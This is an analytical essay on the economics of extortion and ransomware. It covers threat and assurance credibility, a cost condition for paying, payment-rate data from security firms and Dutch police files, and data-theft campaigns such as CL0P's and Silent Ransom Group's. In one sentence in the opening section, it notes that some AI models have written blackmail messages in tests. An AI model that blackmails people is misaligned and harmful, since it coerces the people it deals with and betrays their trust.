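# When Extortion Works, and What That Means for AI Agents

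## How extortion works and what makes paying worthwhile

Extortion is demanding money or some action by threatening harm if the victim refuses. Blackmail is extortion in which the threat is to disclose information. A ransom is a payment demanded for the return of something the extorter already holds, such as a kidnapped relative or the files on a company's computers. Criminals now make many ransom demands using encryption ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files or systems until the attacker supplies a key. In data-theft extortion, they copy the data without locking anything and demand money not to publish or sell it.

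Legal writers often define these terms differently. Shavell, in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, uses "extortion" only for threats of future injury to a person or property and treats blackmail separately. *Competing Theories of Blackmail* points out the oddity that telling a man's wife about his affair is legal, but threatening to tell her unless he pays $100 is a crime. Still, it makes sense to treat blackmail as a kind of extortion, because the victim faces the same kind of decision in every case.

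In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking what you want from making someone give it to you. He was writing about war, but the distinction applies more generally. An extorter gains nothing from a threat unless the victim complies, meaning that the victim hands over all or part of what the extorter demanded. Some AI models have written blackmail messages in tests, but the messages alone are not evidence that the people reading them would comply.

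### Threats, warnings and offers

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) uses the example of a trespasser to distinguish threats from warnings. A landowner who says he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway if the trespasser stayed. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot even if the trespasser stayed. The trespasser therefore needs some special reason to believe him.

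Extortion differs from an ordinary offer in what happens to the person who refuses. A customer who turns down a holiday salesman is no worse off than before, but a passerby who turns down an armed robber gets hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* says that a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves someone below a baseline, and the main philosophical difficulty is choosing that baseline. A ransomware gang can describe its key as a product for sale, and this is accurate if the baseline is the victim's situation after the attack, when the files are already locked. The philosopher David Zimmerman suggested using the situation the person would be in if the proposer had not interfered. His example is an employer who offers starvation wages to a castaway while preventing anyone from building boats. Under that baseline, the gang's proposal is a threat, because the victim would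 still have access to the files if the gang had not locked them.

*Extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes the two by their payoffs. Each side in a trade negotiation threatens at most to walk away, while an extorter threatens to leave the victim worse off than at the start, even though he would lose something himself by doing so. The condition that the extorter also loses fits a kidnapper better than a data thief, who loses almost nothing by publishing a file and might enjoy it. In Schelling's strict vocabulary, such a thief is giving a warning rather than making a threat, but he is still an extorter and a fairly believable one.

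### A credible threat and a credible promise

A victim who expects the harm whatever she does has no reason to pay. The threat "One more step and I shoot" works only with the implied assurance that if you stop, I won't. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that every coercive threat needs a matching assurance, because the purpose of a threat is to give someone a choice. The extorter therefore needs both a credible threat and a credible promise. The victim must believe that he will carry out the threat if she refuses, and that the harm will not follow once she has met the demand. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion between states requires the same pair.

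These two requirements conflict. The behaviour that convinces a victim that an extorter is ruthless also gives her reason to doubt his word. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls this the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more severe and believable weaken the assurance that goes with it.

A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would leave the extorter with nothing to bargain with. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The mate laughs because a man with a cut throat can't tell them anything, and the captain puts the knife away. An extorter can make such a threat more believable by staking a reputation that matters for later victims. Another way is to divide the harm into small steps and carry out the first few, so that the victim expects the rest.

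Extorters usually find it harder to make a credible promise than a credible threat. Schelling contrasts deterrence, which uses a threat to stop someone from acting, with compellence, which uses one to make someone act. A border guard who deters people from crossing proves his good faith every day that he does not shoot. An extorter demands payment before he has to show any restraint, and nothing in the first demand rules out a second. Schelling counts the right to be sued among a company's advantages, because it lets the company make promises that strangers can rely on. A kidnapper has no such right, and even one who wants to free his prisoner may not be able to do so safely, because the prisoner cannot commit to staying silent afterwards. Schelling suggests that the prisoner commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

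*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models an extorter who can carry out the harm only once, and who cannot commit to doing so if he isn't paid or to holding back if he is. If carrying out the threat would leave him worse off, he extracts no money, because the victim knows he would not do it. If he would gain from it, the result depends on how long the relationship can last. When there is a fixed last round, he has no reason to hold back after the final payment, so the victim won't make it. That leaves him no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the victim pays nothing and he carries out the threat. When there is no fixed end, the victim can reasonably keep paying, because the extorter holds back to get the next payment. In this model, repeat extortion, a further demand after the victim has paid, is therefore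 what gives the extorter a reason to keep his promise.

### The payment condition

The victim's two beliefs can go into a simple comparison of costs. Let L be the loss if the harm occurs, p1 the chance of that loss after a refusal, and p0 the chance of it after a payment. Refusing costs p1 × L on average. Paying costs the price R, plus the other costs of paying K (legal risk, say, or the money a repeat demand may extract), plus p0 × L, because the harm may come anyway. So paying is worthwhile only if

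R + K < (p1 − p0) × L

A credible threat makes p1 high, and a credible promise makes p0 low. Both probabilities are the victim's estimates, and either may be wrong. If they are equal, the right-hand side is zero and paying isn't worthwhile at any price, however severe the harm. Costs the victim bears whether or not it pays, such as investigating how the attacker got in, don't affect the comparison.

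The figures below are invented, purely to show how the terms work.

| Invented case | L | p1 | p0 | Ceiling on R + K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked systems, no usable backups | $3m | 0.9 | 0.1 | $2.4m |
| Locked systems, working backups | $0.3m | 0.9 | 0.1 | $0.24m |
| Stolen data | $1m | 0.9 | 0.6 | $0.3m |

Working backups cut the ceiling to a tenth because the victim has less to lose, even though her beliefs about the attacker are the same. The victim of data theft believes the threat as firmly as the other two do. She mainly doubts the promise, because she can't check that a thief has deleted every copy, whereas she could test a key. If she trusted him as much as the others trust their attackers, with p0 at 0.1, her ceiling would be $0.8 million. The other costs also matter more when the ceiling is low. If K is $0.2 million, the highest sensible price for the locked systems without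 backups falls from $2.4 million to $2.2 million, while for the stolen data it falls from $0.3 million to $0.1 million.

Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, derived a simpler rule from a game between one attacker and many organisations. An organisation pays if r ≤ L/b, where r is the ransom, L the cost of permanently losing the data and b the effort it has put into backups. In the terms above, K is zero, p1 is 1 and p0 is 0, so an organisation that refuses always loses whatever its backups do not cover, and one that pays always recovers it. The model also assumes that losses from interrupted business are the same whether or not the organisation pays. That is a strong assumption, because getting back to work sooner is an obvious reason to buy a key. Unlike the bare condition, the model also shows how the attacker sets his price. Facing two groups of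 organisations, he demands either the highest ransom that both groups would pay or the highest that only one would. A well-informed extorter therefore takes nearly everything the victim would have gained by paying.

Real attackers know less than that, and victims can't be sure that paying will get them the key. Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020) model both kinds of uncertainty in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*. The attacker can only guess what the files are worth. The victim does not know whether the attacker is "genuine" and will send the key after payment, or "fake" and will not. If her only options were to pay or abandon the files, she should pay when the ransom is less than the value of the files multiplied by the probability that the attacker is genuine. The model also lets her try to crack the encryption or restore from a backup first, and pay only if that fails.

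### Where victims depart from the rule

Few people do this arithmetic well under a deadline, when fear can make them overestimate both the loss and its likelihood. Schelling thought that any demand for action needs a deadline, since without one "tomorrow never comes", but that too short a deadline makes compliance impossible. Ransomware attackers commonly add a countdown, after which they raise the price or destroy the key. This limits the time victims have to crack a file or test a backup.

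A hurried payment can therefore follow the rule and still turn out to be too high. Suppose the invented company with locked systems gives its backups an even chance of working. Its ceiling is then halfway between $2.4 million and $0.24 million, or $1.32 million, so paying $1 million on the first day is defensible. But if the backups turn out to work, the key was worth only $0.24 million to the company, and it has paid about four times that.

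Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain, does not by itself explain why victims pay. Sharma (2024), in *Taming the Ransomware Threats*, applies prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, to ransom demands. According to prospect theory, people gamble to avoid a certain loss. A ransom is a certain loss, so this tendency alone should push victims towards refusing and hoping for the best. Sharma argues that attackers counter it by shifting the reference point, dwelling on the ruin of the whole business until paying feels like a gain. This is plausible, but Sharma illustrates it with an imaginary company and does not measure how often the tactic succeeds.

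### What one payment does to the next victim

The condition counts only the victim's own gains and losses, so even a victim who applies it perfectly ignores the effect on others. If the invented company pays $1 million when its ceiling was $2.4 million, it comes out $1.4 million ahead. But the payment also rewards the attacker, helps fund the next attack and shows other criminals that similar companies pay. If the resulting harm to others exceeds $1.4 million, the payment leaves victims as a group worse off, even though it was sensible for the company.

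Laszka and colleagues found a version of this gap in simulations with 100 identical organisations. When backups were very cheap, everyone kept good ones, so the attacker had little to hold to ransom and stayed away. At somewhat higher backup costs, each organisation backed up less, and attacks became profitable. They would all have been better off if everyone had kept good backups, but none could deter the attacker alone. This result is about backups, but it works through the ransom that victims are willing to pay.

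Laszka and colleagues cite evidence from kidnapping on the effects of paying. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler concluded from records of terrorist incidents that negotiating and making concessions led to substantially more kidnappings later. In 2017, Laszka and colleagues expected ransomware to behave similarly but had not measured whether it did. They also saw a problem with punishing victims who pay, because the victim may be a hospital with patients at risk, while the people protected by its refusal would be strangers.

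### Why payment rates do not compare

The payment rate is the share of victims in a stated group who pay, and it can't be interpreted without knowing the group. Laszka and colleagues quote two surveys from the early years of mass ransomware. IBM surveyed 600 American business leaders. Almost half reported an attack on their organisation, and 70% of those said the organisation had paid. The security company KnowBe4 found that 96% of those affected had not paid, but it did not describe its sample, so it is unclear whether the two results conflict or describe different groups of victims.

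People also repeat survey percentages without saying which group they cover. Fang and colleagues give the IBM result as 70% of business leaders, without mentioning that it covers only those who had suffered an attack. The figure is about a third of everyone IBM surveyed.

Accurate reports on the same wave of attacks can give different payment rates because they count different companies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals lock the systems of 1,000 companies. Six hundred restore from backups without paying or hiring a negotiator. The other 400 hire a negotiating firm, and 200 of them pay. The firm reports a payment rate of 50%, while the rate among all the companies is 20%. Companies that pay often prefer to keep quiet, so if the police hear from 300 companies, of which only 30 paid, they report a rate of 10%.

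Researchers who traced payments to attackers' Bitcoin wallets could estimate what a campaign earned, but usually not what share of victims had paid, since a victim who refuses leaves no transaction to count. Comparing payment rates from one source over time is more reliable than comparing rates from two sources, as long as the source keeps covering the same sort of victim. If the share of the negotiating firm's clients who pay drops from 50% to 30%, its clients may have become less willing to pay, or the firm may have started to attract companies with better backups.

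## Ransomware that locks systems: which victims pay

Most organisations that suffer a ransomware attack now refuse to pay. Coveware, which negotiates with attackers and helps victims recover, publishes the percentage of its own cases that end in payment every quarter. The rate was 23% in the third quarter of 2025, a record low at the time (Coveware, *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet*, 2025). It reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026 (Coveware, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*), then rose slightly in the third, to just over 20% (Coveware, *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails*, 2026).

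In 2019, 76% of victims paid, according to ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Trends in 2026 Shift Toward Data Extortion Without File Encryption* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency response team. The bulletin compares this with 28% for 2026. Another company's estimate for 2025 is also 28%, so the bulletin's two figures may describe different groups of victims, and the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

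The "nearly 80%" is ambiguous too, because Coveware gives it in a sentence about data theft. It probably covers all cases, because the payment rate for data theft alone was only 15% a quarter earlier, and a rise from 15% to over 20% would be more than slight.

A small part of the recent fall comes from a change in the attacks. In the third quarter of 2025, attackers encrypted files in nearly nine out of ten of Coveware's cases. Since then, more gangs have stopped locking systems and only steal data, and victims of data theft alone pay less often. At that quarter's payment rates (23% overall, 19% for data theft alone), raising the share of cases involving only data theft from a tenth to a half would lower the overall rate by only about two percentage points.

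### Rival estimates

Three other companies publish payment rates. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated one for 2025 in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). The security company Sophos commissioned a survey of victims for *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). GuidePoint, another security company, reported results from its own negotiations, which Hinton (2026) summarised in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*.

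| Source | Group | Period | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its clients, for all kinds of cyber extortion | Third quarter of 2025 | 23% |
| Chainalysis | Payers it can trace, compared with victims that gangs name online | 2025 | About 28% |
| Sophos | 1,214 surveyed organisations with encrypted data | Year to early 2026 | 48% |
| GuidePoint | 29 negotiations for its clients | Third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% |

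The Sophos figure is high mainly because it excludes organisations that stopped the attack before losing any files. The survey covered 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries, all from organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data at 56% of those organisations. The payers make up about 27% of all 2,158, which is close to the Chainalysis estimate.

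Sophos asked respondents how their organisation got its data back and let them choose more than one answer. Of the respondents, 66% chose backups and 48% chose paying the ransom, so at least 14% chose both. The option for paying reads "we paid ransom and got data back", so a victim who paid and got nothing had no obvious answer to choose.

For several years the Sophos rate also moved opposite to Coveware's. It rose from 26% in the 2020 report to 56% in the 2024 report, then fell to 49% and then 48%. This is possibly because Coveware's clients changed, though that is a guess. In 2019 a victim had little reason to call a ransom negotiator unless it was thinking of paying, whereas companies may now call one after any serious attack. Whatever the explanation, the Sophos figures are a good reason not to treat Coveware's fall as a measure of victims everywhere.

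Since refusals to pay don't appear on the blockchain, Chainalysis relies on counts of victims named on leak sites, where gangs publish stolen data or threaten to. These counts are an unreliable basis for a payment rate. Some of the claims are false, and several gangs reposted old victims in 2025, which makes the rate look lower than it is. Gangs also often remove victims who pay. Chainalysis says only that the rate "potentially" reached a record low, but news coverage such as The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* left out "potentially".

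The earlier years of the Chainalysis series also look odd. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives payment rates of 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023, 63.8% for 2024 and 28.8% for 2025. Claimed victims rose by 50% in 2025. If the rate is payments divided by claimed victims, that rise alone would have cut it from 63.8% to about 43%. So a good part of the 2025 drop may have come from gangs naming more victims.

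The share of GuidePoint's negotiations that ended in payment fell from 50% (nine of 18) to just under 21% (about six of 29). Three more payers would have raised the second figure to 31%. GuidePoint warns that its cases over-represent severe attacks, in which victims are more likely to consider paying, and that many of its clients have insurance.

All four companies sell products or services that people buy because of ransomware. Coveware urges victims to bring the payment rate down to zero, and its owner, Veeam, sells backup software. The companies' figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check the case files behind them.

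### Backups and the Dutch case files

The best evidence on why some victims pay and others don't comes from the Netherlands. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) combined 525 attacks reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and 2022 with 116 cases from an incident-response company, which victims hire to investigate attacks and restore their systems. After removing duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on individuals, they had 481 cases. They knew how much the victim had paid, if anything, in 430 of these, and 121 of those victims (28%) had paid.

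Even within these files, the payment rate depends heavily on where the case came from. Of the victims who appeared only in the police files, 21% had paid, compared with 52% of those who appeared only in the company's files. The rate also depends on how researchers treat missing information. When Meurs and several of the same co-authors reanalyzed the data in 2025, they counted 119 payers among all 481 cases, or 24.7%.

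The 2023 paper uses a hurdle model, fitted to the 382 cases with complete information. The model estimates separately whether a victim pays and, using only those who paid, how much. In the table below, the odds of paying are the chance of paying divided by the chance of not paying, and the last column compares victims who are alike in revenue, insurance, year and the other factors in the model.

| Victims | Paid | Odds of paying, other factors equal |
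|---|---|---|
| No backups | 28 of 104 (27%) | Baseline |
| Backups that failed | 45 of 78 (58%) | 1.9 times the baseline (not statistically significant) |
| Backups that partly worked | 24 of 87 (28%) | 0.42 times |
| Backups that fully worked | 13 of 122 (11%) | 0.04 times |
| No confirmed data theft | 82 of 332 (25%) | Baseline |
| Confirmed data theft | 35 of 88 (40%) | 1.3 times (not statistically significant) |

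Working backups have by far the largest effect of any defence in the model. University of Twente's *Ransomware* (2025), an announcement of Meurs's doctorate, describes organisations with recoverable backups as "27 times less likely" to pay. That number is a ratio of odds, so if a victim without backups had an even chance of paying, a similar victim with working ones would have a chance of about 3.5%. The raw payment rates differ much less, at 27% against 11%. The estimate is also imprecise, since only 13 victims with fully working backups paid. The standard error in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 90 times.

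Victims with no backups paid less often than victims whose backups had failed. Meurs and colleagues suggest that companies with valuable data are more likely to make backups. A company without backups may therefore have had little data worth ransoming, which would make its loss L in the payment condition small.

Confirmed data theft had no clear effect on whether victims paid once the model controlled for other factors. Among those who did pay, though, payments were 4.4 times as large when data theft was confirmed. (The paper's abstract gives 5.5 times, but the coefficient in the results works out to 4.4.) Insurance also had no clear effect on whether victims paid, but insured victims who did pay paid larger sums.

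The researchers counted data theft as confirmed if network logs showed unusual uploads or the victim's data appeared on a leak site. Gangs mostly publish the data of victims who refuse to pay, so a theft is more likely to be recorded when the victim refuses. If data theft makes victims more likely to pay, this bias would hide some of the effect. The measure also leaves out unproven claims of theft, even though a victim who believes a false claim feels the same pressure.

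### Outside advice and the negotiation

In the 2023 model, the odds of paying were about 24 times as high for victims found only in the incident-response company's files as for those found only in the police files. A victim with ruined backups and a stalled business will probably hire such a company, while one that can restore its own systems may never do so. The difference therefore doesn't show that the company persuaded victims to pay.

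Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, followed the 481 cases through six separate stages: whether the attacker was open to negotiating, whether the victim negotiated, whether the attacker offered a discount, how large it was, whether the victim paid, and what happened afterwards. For the yes-or-no stages up to payment, they used probit regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the chance of a "yes".

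Hiring an incident-response firm strongly predicted that a victim would negotiate and that the attacker would offer a discount. It no longer predicted payment once the model controlled for those steps. Advisers may still influence payment, since negotiating is a step towards paying and controlling for it removes any influence that works through it. Fully recoverable backups reduced both negotiating and paying, and data theft again had no clear effect on payment.

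Meurs and colleagues also analysed 237 negotiation chats from 23 gangs, taken from a public archive. No victim paid in chats of ten messages or fewer, while about 45% paid in chats of more than a hundred. Victims who mean to pay have more reason to keep talking, so this difference doesn't show that talking leads to paying. In the police and company files, negotiations that lasted longer were less likely to end in payment. A victim in a long negotiation may be bargaining in earnest or stalling while it restores its systems, and neither the number of messages nor the time elapsed shows which.

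The 2025 paper acknowledges that it can identify associations but not causes. The researchers had no measure of how valuable each victim's data was or how far each victim trusted its attacker, two of the main terms in the payment condition. Attackers also base their demands partly on what they think a victim will pay, so the price both reflects and influences the victim's willingness to pay. Most of the cases come from one country, and the data end in early 2023, before much of the recent shift towards stealing data without locking systems.

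The evidence that working backups make victims less likely to pay is still fairly strong. Among victims who had backups, 11% paid when the backups worked and 58% paid when they failed. This is the most useful comparison because both groups had thought their data worth copying. Attackers skilled enough to destroy the backups may also have done more damage elsewhere, which would explain some of the gap. But that is unlikely to explain all of it, because a working backup gives victims the same data the attacker is trying to sell back to them.

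### Downtime, sector and size

Victims with backups can still lose days restoring their files. Some of the Sophos respondents who both paid and used backups may have bought a decryption key to save time, while others may have paid because their backups covered only some of their files.

The Dutch papers do not measure the cost of each day of downtime, so the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. Meurs and colleagues cite interviews that Connolly and Borrion conducted with 41 British victims. Eight had paid, mainly to avoid bankruptcy. In one Dutch case from 2020, a service company paid €300,000 after two hours of negotiation, with no discount. It then waited two more days for a working key and was down for nine days in all.

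Still, most victims who pay get a key. Coveware's *Ransom amounts rise 90% in Q1 as Ryuk ransomware increases* (2019) reported that 96% of paying companies received a working decryption tool in the first quarter of that year. Of the 119 payers in the Dutch files, three got no key and eight got one that was late or worked only partly at first. At least nine faced a further demand. One company with no backups paid €10,000, and the attacker then asked for about €1.3 million, saying the price was per server. The company refused and spent €2.5 million to €3.5 million on recovery. Paying again looks cheaper on those numbers, but by then the company had good reason to doubt the attacker's promise.

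Differences between sectors partly fit the idea that victims who provide urgent services are more likely to pay. In the Sophos survey, 72% of state and local government bodies with encrypted data paid, compared with 32% of retailers. Sophos attributes the high figure to pressure to restore public services quickly. The rate for healthcare organisations was 45%, slightly below the average, although the same reasoning would put hospitals near the top. In the Dutch files, only one of 12 government victims paid. Twelve cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and any rules against public bodies paying would also lower the rate.

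Coveware reports that mid-sized companies are more likely to pay, though usually smaller sums, while large ones increasingly refuse. The gang Akira, which attacks many companies and makes modest demands, is paid more often than average. In the Dutch files, revenue predicted how much victims paid, but not whether they paid. Attackers seem to base their demands on revenue. In the Sophos survey, the median demand was $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion.

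### Fewer payers but similar revenue

A gang's income is the number of attacks multiplied by the payment rate and the average payment, so it can hold steady while the payment rate falls. Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, 8% less than the $892 million in 2024. This fall may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. Its first estimate for 2024 was only $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million.

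The Chainalysis figures suggest that larger payments made up for most of the lost ones. Suppose again that the payment rate is payments divided by claimed victims. With 50% more victims and a rate that fell from 63.8% to 28.8%, the number of payments dropped by about a third. Revenue fell by only 8%, so the average payment must have risen by more than a third. The median payment rose much more, from $12,738 to $59,556, which suggests that many of the smallest payments disappeared.

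The same thing happened on a small scale among GuidePoint's clients. Nine paid an average of $240,000 in the third quarter of 2025, and about six paid an average of $321,000 a year later. The payment rate fell by more than half, but the total paid fell by only about 11%, from $2.16 million to $1.93 million.

A few very large payments can also keep revenue up. In the second quarter of 2026, when the payment rate among Coveware's clients reached its record low, their average payment rose by 176% to $1,880,612, while the median halved to $150,000. Coveware attributes the gap mainly to a handful of large payments over stolen data, notably by law firms.

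Both measures reversed direction the next quarter. Coveware reported that the average payment fell by 45% to $1,025,278, while the median rose by 167% to $400,000. The median better shows what a typical paying victim pays, but the average is more useful for working out the gangs' income, because multiplying it by the number of payers gives the total.

In 13 of the 430 cases in the Dutch files (3%), the victim paid despite having fully working backups. These victims paid €19.7 million in total, 39% of all the ransom money in the sample.

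## Stolen data and the promise of silence: why fewer victims pay

Backups were victims' best defence when gangs only locked files, but they can't stop a gang that also steals data from publishing it. Even so, companies pay for silence even less often than they pay for keys to unlock their files. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports that 19% of Coveware's clients who faced data theft alone paid in the third quarter of 2025. That rate fell to a historic low of 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware attributes the slight rise since then to ordinary variation between quarters.

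Many victims of data theft never hire a negotiating firm, and some never answer the thief, so the share who pay is probably lower among all victims than among these firms' clients.

### CL0P's five mass thefts

The ransomware gang CL0P has run the same scheme five times since 2021. It buys a zero-day exploit (a way in through a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed) for a program that many companies use to transfer or store files. It then copies as much data as it can before anyone notices and sends each company a separate demand. It does not lock any files, and it often never enters the victim's own network. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid each time.

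| Software | Year | Organisations affected | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | Close to 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100 to 150 | Close to 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None among Coveware's cases |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | No figure | No figure, but among the lowest of any CL0P campaign |

In 2021, stealing data without also locking the victim's systems was still fairly new. Victims doubted they could find out what the gang had taken, regulators were still working out how to enforce breach-reporting rules, and many companies thought paying would end the problem. Coveware thinks CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars from the Accellion theft, using an exploit that reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand.

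The biggest drop in the payment rate came between GoAnywhere and MOVEit, which were only a few months apart. Companies are unlikely to have changed their minds about paying that quickly. Coveware points out that many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what CL0P had copied, so they didn't need to ask the gang. The 2,000 to 3,000 organisations counted as MOVEit victims also include some that the theft affected only indirectly, for instance because a supplier used the software. Some of these may never have received a demand, and counting them makes the payment rate look lower. Coveware's estimates imply that more victims paid after MOVEit (50 to 75) than after GoAnywhere (20 to 30).

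The stolen Cleo data was not very sensitive, which could also explain the result. So the first four thefts don't show whether victims had become less willing to pay or CL0P had stolen less sensitive data.

The Oracle theft is the most informative of the five because neither excuse applies. Companies use Oracle E-Business Suite to run functions such as finance and purchasing, so the stolen data was often commercially sensitive, and most victims could not reconstruct what CL0P had taken. Coveware says those conditions would have led many victims to negotiate and pay in 2021, but very few did either in 2025.

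The Oracle victims had a lot to lose and good reason to believe the threat. Under the payment condition, if they still refused, they probably thought paying would do little to reduce the harm or would create new problems. For example, Coveware says criminals increasingly harass companies that start talking to them, including by making hoax emergency calls that send armed police to an executive's home. The evidence is limited because Coveware saw only its own cases and didn't publish a payment rate for the Oracle campaign.

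Gangs that copied CL0P's approach did no better. Coveware says that few victims paid after the 2024 thefts from customers of the data-storage company Snowflake, or after a series of thefts from customer databases in 2025, most of them attributed to a group called ShinyHunters.

### How the promise of deletion lost credibility

In February 2024, police forces from several countries took down LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware gangs, and discovered that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Until then, many lawyers and incident responders had told victims that LockBit would keep its promises because its income depended on its reputation. Coveware says this advice seemed reasonable at the time, because stolen data seldom appeared online after a victim paid.

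Victims had paid LockBit to delete their data, but it had not done so, and none of them could have known. The discovery does not show that LockBit later published that data. But a gang that keeps a copy can sell it, lose it to another thief or make a new demand years later, when it may no longer care about its reputation.

The attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims across the United States, shows how quickly that can happen. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company UnitedHealth, told a Senate committee in May 2024 that he had decided to pay the ransom, $22 million in bitcoin. The gang, ALPHV, shut down soon after the money arrived. A hacker who said he had carried out the attack for ALPHV complained that the gang had cheated him of his share, and said he still had the data. In April 2024 a second gang, RansomHub, demanded money for the data. ALPHV had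 also locked Change's systems, so the company was not paying for silence alone, but the case resembles the last round in Shavell and Spier's model, in which an extorter who expects no further payments has no reason to hold back.

After a victim pays, a second demand sometimes goes to someone else. In December 2024, hackers stole student and teacher records from PowerSchool, whose software is common in North American schools. PowerSchool paid and received a video that appeared to show the hackers deleting the files. In May 2025, PowerSchool acknowledged that someone was demanding money from several school districts, apparently over the same data. The districts had not negotiated the first payment and could not enforce its terms.

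Something similar may have happened to customers of the software company Klue. In June 2026, a new group called Icarus stole millions of their sales records, including contacts and pricing details. According to Coveware, a separate criminal group had samples of the data and the victims' names even after a ransom was supposedly paid to have the data deleted. Coveware describes the payment only as purported, so this case is weaker evidence than the other two.

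Krebs on Security (2026) reported on SLSH, a loose English-speaking group that harasses its victims and seems to have no interest in building a record of keeping its word. Allison Nixon, who tracks the group for the security consultancy Unit 221B, advises victims to tell SLSH that they are not paying and then stop talking.

It is hard to say how often extortionists break their promise to keep stolen data secret. The repeat demands in the Dutch case files are weak evidence, because most ransomware attacks in that period involved locked systems. Well-known cases are a biased sample, because companies whose payments did buy silence have good reason to keep quiet, while second demands often become public. Victims may therefore now overestimate the risk, having once underestimated it. Whether or not their estimate is accurate, victims who expect to be cheated have less reason to pay.

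### What payment cannot buy

Laws on reporting data breaches generally apply once an outsider has obtained the data, so a victim may have to report the theft even if the thief keeps his promise not to publish. Coveware tells its clients that paying does not release them from these duties and does little to reduce the chance of a lawsuit.

Companies that paid hackers instead of disclosing a breach have made things worse for themselves. In 2016, Uber paid hackers $100,000 to delete data about millions of drivers and customers, and did not report the breach. New managers later uncovered the payment, and the company went through considerable turmoil over it, according to *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked* in Communications of the ACM.

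A secret payment can also become the subject of a lawsuit. Law360's *In Novel Case, Insurer Sues Own Law Firm After Data Breach* (2020) describes a claim by the insurer Hiscox against Warden Grier, a Kansas City law firm that had represented its policyholders for more than 15 years. Hiscox alleged that the firm had paid a hacking gang without telling Hiscox or any affected clients.

Extorters also cannot prove that they have deleted stolen data, and victims now know this. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) describes a negotiation with Silent Ransom Group, a gang that extorts law firms. A firm's representative said its executives had authorised $1 million but wanted proof that the gang would destroy every digital and physical copy of the data. The representative cited LockBit as the reason for asking.

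The same leak exposed another weakness in the promise of silence, because the gang couldn't keep its own records secret. According to Coveware, the leaked chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents from becoming public. An unidentified person had posted the chats online, so the gang may not have broken its word to these victims.

All this reduces what a victim should be willing to pay. The hypothetical data-theft victim in the first section stood to lose $1 million and could sensibly pay up to $300,000. If $800,000 of that loss is the cost of notices, lawyers and lawsuits that will follow whether or not the data appears online, payment can prevent only the remaining $200,000. If paying still lowers the chance of publication from 0.9 to 0.6, the most the victim should pay falls to $60,000, and a modest legal bill for arranging the payment could use up most of that.

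### The law firms that paid millions

Silent Ransom Group, also known as Luna Moth, has earned very large sums from this kind of extortion. It has consistently targeted American law firms since spring 2023, according to the FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026). Its members call employees, pretend to be from the firm's IT department and ask for remote access to a computer. If that fails, the group sends someone to the office to copy files onto a portable drive. Once it has the files, it threatens to sell or publish them, and it sometimes calls the firm's clients to add pressure.

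In 2026 the trade publication The Insurer reported that three firms had paid the group. Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid between $18 million and $20 million within three days of the demand, according to Legal Cheek's *Weil reportedly pays up to $20 million after hackers steal client data*. *Ни денег, ни гарантий* (Antipov, 2026) relays The Insurer's figures for Goodwin Procter (about $10 million) and WilmerHale (at least $18 million). If these figures are right, the three firms paid at least $46 million in total.

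These reports all come from one outlet, and Weil did not comment on whether it had paid. Bloomberg Law's *Lewis Brisbois Cyberattack Shows Shift in Big Law Threat* (2026) offers some separate support. In it, Melissa Ventrone, a lawyer who advises on data security, said she had heard of a firm, which she didn't name, paying $10 million to keep hacked data from getting out.

The leaked chats point to much larger totals. Martin reports that they contain records on about 50 organisations, mostly law firms, and roughly $200 million in claimed settlements. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) puts the alleged total at $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, an average of $7.7 million each. That total is about a quarter of all the ransomware payments Chainalysis traced for 2025.

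The totals could be inflated, because they come from the gang itself and its messages also contain boasts and abandoned plans. Chainalysis examined cryptocurrency addresses in the leak and tied them to known extortions by the group, but warned that it could not vouch for everything in the archive. The three payments reported by The Insurer are at least consistent in size with the gang's totals.

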